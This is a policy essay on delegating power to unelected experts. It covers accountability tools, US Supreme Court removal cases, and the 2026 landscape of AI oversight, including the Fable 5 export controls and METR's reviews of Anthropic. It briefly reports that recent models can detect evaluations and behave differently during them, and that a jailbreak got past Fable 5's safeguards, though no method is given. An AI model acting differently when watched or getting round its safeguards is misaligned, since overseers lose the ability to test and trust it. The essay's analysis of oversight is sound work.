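The evidence therefore supports delegation most strongly where a legislature can state one measurable goal and learn fairly soon whether the experts are meeting it. The support is much weaker for decisions about rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert thinks that a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would add hardly any support for the second expert's view, because that outcome is 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second. It would take about 250 years without a disaster to shift the odds between them by a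 factor of ten. A regulator that relied on the wrong expert could not find out from experience until it was too late.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction. The typical specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical superforecaster at 1%. Their estimates for extinction caused by artificial intelligence were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their estimates barely converged.

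In 2025, when the first few years of forecasts had come due, the institute tested whether accuracy about the near future could settle such disputes. Both groups had underestimated the progress of AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so that July. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear connection with how much long-run danger they expected. Short-range tests can still improve a regulator's work, just as aviation authorities learn from near misses without waiting for crashes, but they are less help in choosing which expert to believe about something that has never happened.

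Disputed goals are a separate problem that better forecasting would not solve. Studies of central banks can use lower inflation as a measure of success because nearly everyone wants it. If people disagree about how much safety to give up for how much benefit, there is no such measure, and an independent body could meet its objective every year while half the country thought the objective was wrong.

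## Can unelected decision-makers be held to account?

Voters cannot dismiss a central banker or a regulator whose decisions they dislike, so somebody else has to be able to demand an explanation and act on a bad one. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between decision-makers and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or a minister. The decision-makers have to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and judge their answers, and they may face consequences if the judgement goes against them. These can be formal, such as dismissal, or informal, such as embarrassment on television.

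By this definition, an agency that publishes all its papers is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question its leaders and act on their answers. Bovens also treats accountability as only one kind of control. When a legislature writes an agency's mandate or chooses its members, it controls the agency before there is any decision to account for.

| Tool | What it contributes | What it controls | What it costs in independence |
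|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | A standard for judging the experts | Which questions they may decide | Little, unless politicians keep rewriting it |
| Appointment | Control in advance | Who decides | Little with long, staggered terms, but a lot if a government can fill every seat at once |
| Published reasons | Information | Decisions that nobody could defend in public | Little, though members may speak less freely |
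| Legislative hearings | Debate | How well the experts can defend their record | Little, unless legislators press for particular decisions |
| Court review | Debate and consequences | Whether the experts kept to the law and a fair procedure | Little towards politicians, but judges may substitute their own judgement |
| Override | Consequences | A single decision | Depends on how hard it is to use |
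| Removal | Consequences | The conduct of individuals | Little if limited to misconduct, nearly everything if at will |
| Budget | Consequences | How much the agency can do | A lot if politicians set it every year |
| Expiry date | Consequences | Whether the agency survives | Grows as the date approaches |

Most of these tools work well only with a clear mandate, such as the Bank of England's inflation target. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, a vaguer mandate to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices. Legislators can question its commissioners about decisions they disagree with, but can hardly show that the commissioners have failed.

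Long terms limit how much control a president gains by appointing officials. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If every governor served in full, a president would fill two of the seven seats in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. Governors often leave early, so presidents usually fill more. A president who could dismiss governors at will could remove all seven at once, although the Senate would still have to confirm their replacements.

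Legislative hearings can lead officials to resign even when legislators have no power to remove them. In 2017 the Bank of England promoted Charlotte Hogg to deputy governor. The Bank's rules required her to declare that her brother worked for Barclays, which the Bank supervised, and she had not done so. The House of Commons Treasury Committee could not block the appointment, but it reported that her competence fell short of the standard required, and she resigned the same day.

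Courts mostly check whether experts have stayed within the law, but these checks can force experts to give better reasons. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown that its purchases of government bonds were proportionate to their side effects, and gave the bank three months to do so. The bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued.

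An expiry date is the harshest of these tools. It forces an agency's supporters to win a new vote to keep the agency. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts describes its effect on America's early central banks. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, regretted it, and founded a second bank in 1816. President Andrew Jackson, who loathed the second bank, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and his opposition alone was enough to defeat its supporters. The country then went without a central bank for some 80 years and suffered financial panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, which Roberts blames partly on Jackson.

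### Open letters and the Treasury's override

The Bank of England has to account publicly for large misses of its inflation target, and neither it nor the government can postpone this. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the Bank's committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and how the committee is weighing inflation against output and jobs. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor must write again. The Chancellor publishes a reply.

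Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote the first open letter to the Chancellor in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%. Mark Carney later had to explain why inflation was too low, and Andrew Bailey wrote a series of letters during the inflation that began in 2021. The letters provide information and some debate, but the only consequence is embarrassment. Chancellors have generally replied by endorsing the Bank's approach, and no governor has lost the job over a letter. The letters are probably useful mainly because a published statistic triggers them, so a governor cannot choose when to explain.

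The Treasury's power to override the Bank is a stronger tool. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury consults the governor.
2. It must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it to act.
3. It makes an order giving the Bank directions, and puts the order before Parliament.
4. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. (Long parliamentary breaks do not count towards the 28 days.)
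5. Even with their approval, it lapses after three months.

While the order is in force, the Bank's legal duty to keep prices stable is suspended. The Act does not define extreme circumstances and leaves the Treasury to judge whether they exist, so a court would probably be slow to overrule the Treasury. The main restraints are publicity, the vote in Parliament and the likely rise in borrowing costs.

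No government has used the power, not even in the financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic or the inflation that followed. Susanne Lohmann's model, in which a government incurs a loss if it overrules its central banker, suggests that the power could still affect policy without being used. Take the earlier example of the inflation-averse central banker, in which people expect 2.5% inflation, and suppose that overruling the banker would add 10 to the government's loss. If an oil shock cuts output by 2%, the government would gain 8.1 by taking over, which is less than 10, so it doesn't. If the shock cuts output by 4%, it would gain 16.9. To avoid being overruled, the banker lets inflation rise to 3.9% instead of the 3.3% the banker would prefer, which is just enough to stop the government from acting.

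An unused power is therefore weak evidence either way. An override, like revocation, should be hard to use, but not so hard that the banker can ignore the possibility of it.

Australia's version puts more emphasis on who is responsible. If the government and the Reserve Bank of Australia cannot agree, the bank's board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its views. The government can then set the policy by a formal order, but it must accept responsibility for the policy and put the order, its own reasons and the board's statement before Parliament within 15 sitting days. Voters can compare the two arguments and know whom to blame. Australian governments have never used this power either. A 2023 review recommended abolishing it, but Parliament kept it the following year. While the bill was under debate, the Green party demanded that the Treasurer use the power to cut interest rates,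 and he refused. One drawback of an override is that anyone who dislikes an interest rate can ask why the government has not changed it.

### *Humphrey's Executor* and *Loper Bright*

American presidents have no such override, so the main dispute in the United States has been about removing officials. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms, allowed no more than three of them to come from one party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The limit on removal is a *for-cause protection*, a rule that an official can be fired only for stated reasons.

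In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It described the FTC as a body of experts whose work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", because it filled in the details of laws and ruled on individual cases. The Court reasoned that the commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power, so Congress could limit his power to dismiss them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied the ruling broadly to boards with several members. Congress went on to create dozens of these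 boards.

As Justice Neil Gorsuch points out in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Humphrey was a former congressman with friends in the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and he seems to have owed his job mainly to party loyalty rather than expertise. For-cause protection applies to whoever holds the post, so it protects experts only if presidents appoint them.

Courts have also changed how closely they supervise agencies. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges who found a law ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, because the law did not clearly specify who should pay. The Supreme Court's six conservative justices overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves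 what a law means. Judges may still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress can expressly give an agency discretion.

Justice Elena Kagan objected that many of these questions are technical, such as when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein", which determines how the law regulates some drugs. She also pointed out that agencies answer to an elected president, while judges don't answer to voters. This is a good reply to the claim that *Loper Bright* is a gain for democracy. The ruling makes agencies more accountable to the law, but where a law is unclear, it moves the decision from unelected officials to unelected judges, who usually know less about the subject.

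### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, but wrote that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Roberts's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

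1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out.
2. No president can do this alone, so other officials exercise the president's power on his behalf.
3. The president can answer for those officials only if he is free to dismiss them.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, all of which is executive power.
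5. Congress therefore may not limit the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

Roberts cited a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which he read as recognising that presidents could dismiss the heads of departments. He also argued on democratic grounds that people should know whom to thank when officials use power well, and "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when they do not. He doubted that independent agencies had ever been free of politics, and quoted an article that Kagan wrote before she became a judge to argue that an agency protected from the president tends to come more under Congress's influence. In his account, for-cause protection had mostly replaced one forum, in Bovens's sense, with another: the president with Congress.

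Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. During the ratification debates, Alexander Hamilton had written that removing an official would need the Senate's consent. Congress had been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this.

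Sotomayor accepted that officials should be responsive to the president, but thought that Congress could weigh this against continuity, impartiality and expertise. Presidents could also influence the FTC by choosing its chair, having a say in its budget through the White House budget office, and removing a commissioner who did the job badly. She cited changes in the FTC's priorities from one administration to the next as evidence that these powers worked.

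On accountability alone, the majority has a good case against the FTC in particular. In 2024 the commission tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from moving to a rival firm. This was a large choice about who should gain and who should lose, made under a vague mandate, and Tucker's tests would leave such choices to politicians. Voters who disliked the ban had no clear way to punish the people who wrote it.

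The majority's reasoning does not depend on any of this, and it applies equally to agencies with narrow technical jobs. It also strengthens one part of accountability but weakens the others. A president who can dismiss officials at will does not have to give reasons, and the officials may hesitate to publish findings he dislikes. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, so there was nobody from the other party to write a dissent. Voters can judge the president's handling of the FTC only along with everything else he does, and they cannot vote out a president in his second term.

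Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that the ruling left these agencies with wide powers to make rules and decide disputes. When Congress granted those powers, it probably assumed that presidents would not control the agencies, but now they do. Congress could pass a law to take the powers back, but the president would have good reason to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes.

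Congress delegated powers by simple majorities but may now need a much larger majority to recover them, which is a serious problem for the argument that delegation is democratic because an elected legislature can reverse it. Expiry dates would have helped, because the powers would then have lapsed unless Congress renewed them. Gorsuch wants the courts to strike down laws that give agencies too much discretion. That would limit the president's power, but it would also mean judges decide how much Congress may delegate to anyone, including experts.

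### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court ruled on the same day in the case of Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 a federal housing official, William Pulte, accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the board, to get cheaper mortgages. Less than half an hour after Pulte published the accusation, Trump called on her to resign. Five days later he announced that he had dismissed her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that Cook denied the allegation, and she went to court to challenge her dismissal.

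The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that the governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional and that a president must follow a fair procedure before removing one. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement.

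Roberts rejected the government's argument that only the president could decide what counted as "cause". He cited *Loper Bright*, because judges must interpret a law for themselves even when it gives the executive discretion. That doctrine had taken some power away from expert agencies, but here it protected an expert from the president. Roberts did not define cause fully, but he set a "substantial threshold". Courts should consider how serious the misconduct was, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president really thinks the governor unfit or just wants someone "more congenial".

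The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether Trump could eventually remove her. He may try again with a proper procedure, and she may then ask the courts to review his reasons. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional.

Expertise does not easily explain why the exception covers only the Federal Reserve. Running a nuclear safety regulator takes at least as much technical knowledge as setting interest rates, yet Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. In *Slaughter*, Roberts showed little sympathy for what he called the "promised land of technocratic governance".

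Roberts gives a historical reason for treating the Federal Reserve differently. The founders made the First Bank of the United States independent of the president, their successors did the same for the Second Bank, and he sees the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition. He explains that the founders did so because Hamilton wanted a bank that could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies" and feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in it. Hamilton's reasoning is an early form of Kydland and Prescott's argument about promises, which does not depend on expertise.

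That argument cannot be the whole legal basis either, because governments are tempted to break promises in other fields, such as the prices that power companies may charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees some of those prices, is also on Sotomayor's list. The legal case therefore depends mostly on history, which is open to dispute. Thomas points out that the early banks were corporations with no governmental power, and that they did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The First Bank's directors answered only to private shareholders, and the president appointed just 5 of the Second Bank's 25. The president appoints all of the Federal Reserve's governors, and the board regulates much of the banking industry.

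Roberts answers that a tradition can grow with the economy, and that the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy has survived. Sotomayor agrees that traditions can grow but asks why only this one may, a question Roberts does not fully answer. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, argues more practically that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilize the American and world economies. He may well be right, but the majority in *Slaughter* gave little weight to similar worries about other agencies. The evidence that political pressure raises inflation makes the exception for the Federal Reserve fairly easy to defend as policy, though it is harder to defend as a reading of the Constitution.

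The exception has limits. In a footnote, Roberts warns that Congress may not be free to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Congress therefore could not safely protect another kind of regulator by housing it in the central bank.

### What *Slaughter* leaves to the lower courts

The Supreme Court left several groups of officials for later cases. It said that specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, raise different questions, and it did not say how its ruling applies to bodies that mainly decide disputes but also do other work. Sotomayor names the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on conflicts between employers and unions, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. In December 2025, before *Slaughter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled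 that the president could dismiss members of both.

Protection from dismissal matters more for expertise when it covers lower-ranking officials, since most government specialists are civil servants and not heads of agencies. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, notes that *Slaughter* does not directly address these officials' protection but makes it easier to argue that the president may dismiss them too. The majority's reasoning supports that argument because it relies on an unbroken chain of responsibility from the lowest official to the president, but an 1886 precedent allows Congress to protect junior officers appointed by a department head. If the courts extended *Slaughter* to civil servants, presidents could dismiss the staff who write the technical assessments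 as well as the commissioners who act on them.

The agencies that *Slaughter* clearly covers keep their formal powers, but may now be less able to use them against a president's wishes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still refuse to license a reactor, and no president can sign the licence instead. But a president can dismiss commissioners who refuse and nominate others. Trump had already dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

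The ruling gives Congress more freedom to protect expert advisers than expert decision-makers. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to enforce the law. Gorsuch, who would restrict delegation much further, also accepts that Congress can enlist experts to advise it. Congress can therefore still protect specialists who investigate and report to it. But if it lets them issue binding orders to companies, including AI developers, the president will probably be able to dismiss them at will.

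## AI oversight as it stands in 2026

Most bodies that examine *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, are expert advisers. They can study, test or warn, but a government or the company that built the model decides what to do next. In June 2026, political officials in the US government forced two models off the market without publishing any expert finding.

| Body | What its experts may do | Who decides what follows |
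|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Review the research | Any government that reads it |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | Review the research every year | Member states |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and report the results | The company, or ministers using other laws |
| CAISI (United States) | Test models that companies volunteer | The company, or other parts of the government |
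| EU scientific panel | Send the regulator a formal alert | The European Commission |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Check a company's safety controls | The company |

### Reports and tests

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About a hundred experts review the research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers can reduce the risk. Their job is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The United Nations General Assembly gave a similar role to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that is supposed to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive".

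Both bodies are at the bottom of the scale of expert power, alongside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their modest role helps, because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still accept the same account of the evidence. But somebody has to decide which risks to cover, and Pamuk found this difficulty in all advice that tries to be both neutral and useful. The General Assembly made one such choice when it limited the panel to non-military AI, which puts autonomous weapons outside the panel's remit however strong the evidence on them becomes.

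The UK AI Security Institute tests new AI models by agreement with the companies that make them, often before release. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said from the start that it would not be a regulator. If its staff find that a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, they can tell the company and ministers, but they cannot delay the release. Rost (2026) also notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, and that even full access to a model's internals does not solve this.

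The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, mainly for national security risks, and has no power to block a release.

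On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order gives the leading role to security officials and the Treasury, who were to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI, which might have been expected to lead. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, whom the other departments only have to consult.

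The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The director of the National Security Agency can officially decide whether a model is covered, but under the order that decision doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

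### How the European alert works

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives outside experts a more formal way to start an investigation. It created a scientific panel of independent specialists to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It works like this:

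1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's stricter category for models with "systemic risk".
2. The panel sends the AI Office an alert that sets out the relevant facts and the reasons for its suspicion, and names a contact at the company.
3. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states. It may then use its powers to look into the matter.
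4. It can demand documents from the company. It can also test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through its source code.
5. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the company, which can offer commitments of its own.
6. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

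The panel controls only the first two steps. Under the Act, the Commission "may" take the third but doesn't have to. The Act also doesn't require it to publish its reasons, as British ministers must when they depart from the Climate Change Committee's advice. An alert is therefore a recommendation to investigate, though it goes to a body that can act on it.

The European panel can warn the Commission about a danger without being asked, whereas the FDA's drug committees have to wait for the agency to consult them. This power matters most when officials would rather not know about a danger, because the Commission has to decide what to do about a written warning.

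There appears to be no public record of the panel using this power. The panel could have alerted the AI Office without publicity, and the Commission could not enforce these rules against companies until August 2026, so the lack of a record is weak evidence about how well the procedure works.

### Fable 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, his Commerce Department took much more drastic action against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, by imposing export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of writing prompts that got past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS on 16 June that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the concern to White House officials and that the president had agreed with it.

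Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its more advanced model, Mythos 5. The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone. In practice, the department's formal authority over exports let it decide whether anyone could use the models.

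The government had serious reasons. Officials feared that people could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, which its safeguards were meant to prevent. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told PBS that national security and cybersecurity experts inside the government were among those alarmed. If they were right, each extra day of public access was dangerous, and publishing the details would have shown attackers what to do. The classified test could not help yet, because the order had allowed 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it.

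Anthropic said that other models, including some that anyone can download, could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. According to Ramkumar, many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon report agreed and thought the government had overreacted. If they were right about the other models, removing Fable 5 would have given little protection, because an attacker could have switched to one of them. Dozens of researchers and technology workers also signed an open letter saying that the decision had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems.

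Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects mainly to the government's procedure. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government approval of AI models, but argues that an open licensing system would have been better. A regulator acting under a law passed by Congress would have had to publish its reasons and let the company challenge them. Here the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe.

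This criticism is strong even if the decision was correct. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over the military's use of AI, and the Defense Department had classified the company as a supply chain risk. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so outsiders could suspect it of bias for or against the company. Because the government published no finding, they had to trust officials they had some reason to doubt. A published finding, with the dangerous details removed, could have helped them judge whether the government was responding to a real danger or continuing a quarrel.

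By mid-July, after private negotiations, the Commerce Department had allowed Fable 5 back. The new version had additional safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. This suggests the government obtained a real change, but outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the original problem. Other developers could not learn from the case what would make a model too dangerous to release. Londoño notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company might well agree to a voluntary test that it would otherwise have declined.

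The order's promise not to create a licensing system did not prevent any of this, because it limited only what the section on testing could authorise, and the Commerce Department used a different law. The experts who assessed the danger, whether at Amazon or in the government, had considerable influence over the outcome but no public responsibility for it. Sweden's Public Health Agency, which had similar influence during the pandemic, at least published its recommendations.

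### The White House accord

In September 2026 the administration tried a gentler approach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. (xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which some later reports name instead.) "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

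1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

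The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On 4 October he set up a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that the other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They report to the president and his chief of staff. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

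On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding.

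The company therefore chooses and hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of its own board. Suppose an auditor concludes that a company's controls would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and the managers disagree. The auditor can take the matter to the board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem. If the committee sides with the managers, the company can release the model. The accord gives the auditor no one else to appeal to and sets no penalty for the company. The auditor could resign, or publish the finding if the contract allowed it.

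In the earlier cases, advisers reported to someone voters could remove, or at least to someone who answered to such a person. These auditors report to directors whose legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders. Weber's argument about political responsibility does not support leaving the decision with directors.

The accord still has some value. An independent committee that receives a written warning cannot later claim it was not told, which might matter in a lawsuit. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one could be taking a legal risk. Nobody has tested either possibility under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies could start within months, while Congress might take years to pass a law.

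Some auditors may be more independent than the accord requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It wanted them to report on evidence that it could not publish itself because some of that evidence would help criminals or competitors.

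### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had reviewed Anthropic's safety reports before. In May 2026 it found that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about the risk.

METR's terms with Anthropic became more favourable over the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, but did not use the veto and removed nothing. For the reviews that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether this affected the findings.

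The November reviews concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models help to build better models, which in turn help to build better ones, progress could become too fast for the people trying to keep AI safe. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it if progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

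The METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

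That figure is very uncertain. METR's main measure combined the results of many tests into one score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Its baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so "twice as fast" in the review does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

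Publication gave the public a better account of what Anthropic knew. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less confident in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

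This is a small, clear case of inductive risk. The evidence was the same in both versions, and someone had to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 to warrant a warning. The company made that judgement about its own threshold, and readers knew how narrow the gap was only because METR told them. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

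Five days later Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. The timing does not prove that METR's work led to this statement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that an earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work probably made it harder for the company to keep saying "not yet", and it certainly gave outsiders a way to check the claim.

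However, they could check only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The second half of the threshold depends on whether AI was the main cause of the speed-up, and the removed evidence included the evaluators' reasons for thinking it was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that readers could not see the analysis of what might slow progress down. An agency in METR's position would fail Tucker's test that outside experts can judge its work, because a rival researcher who doubted the 80% figure could not examine the evidence for it.

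Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Publishing them might have worsened the problem METR was studying. This justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a government body that could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

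METR has no such power. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information and could have declined the whole review, and METR could not order the company to slow down, whatever it found. The November reviews do not show that this lack of power made a difference, because METR thought the immediate risk was low and did not ask Anthropic to stop anything.

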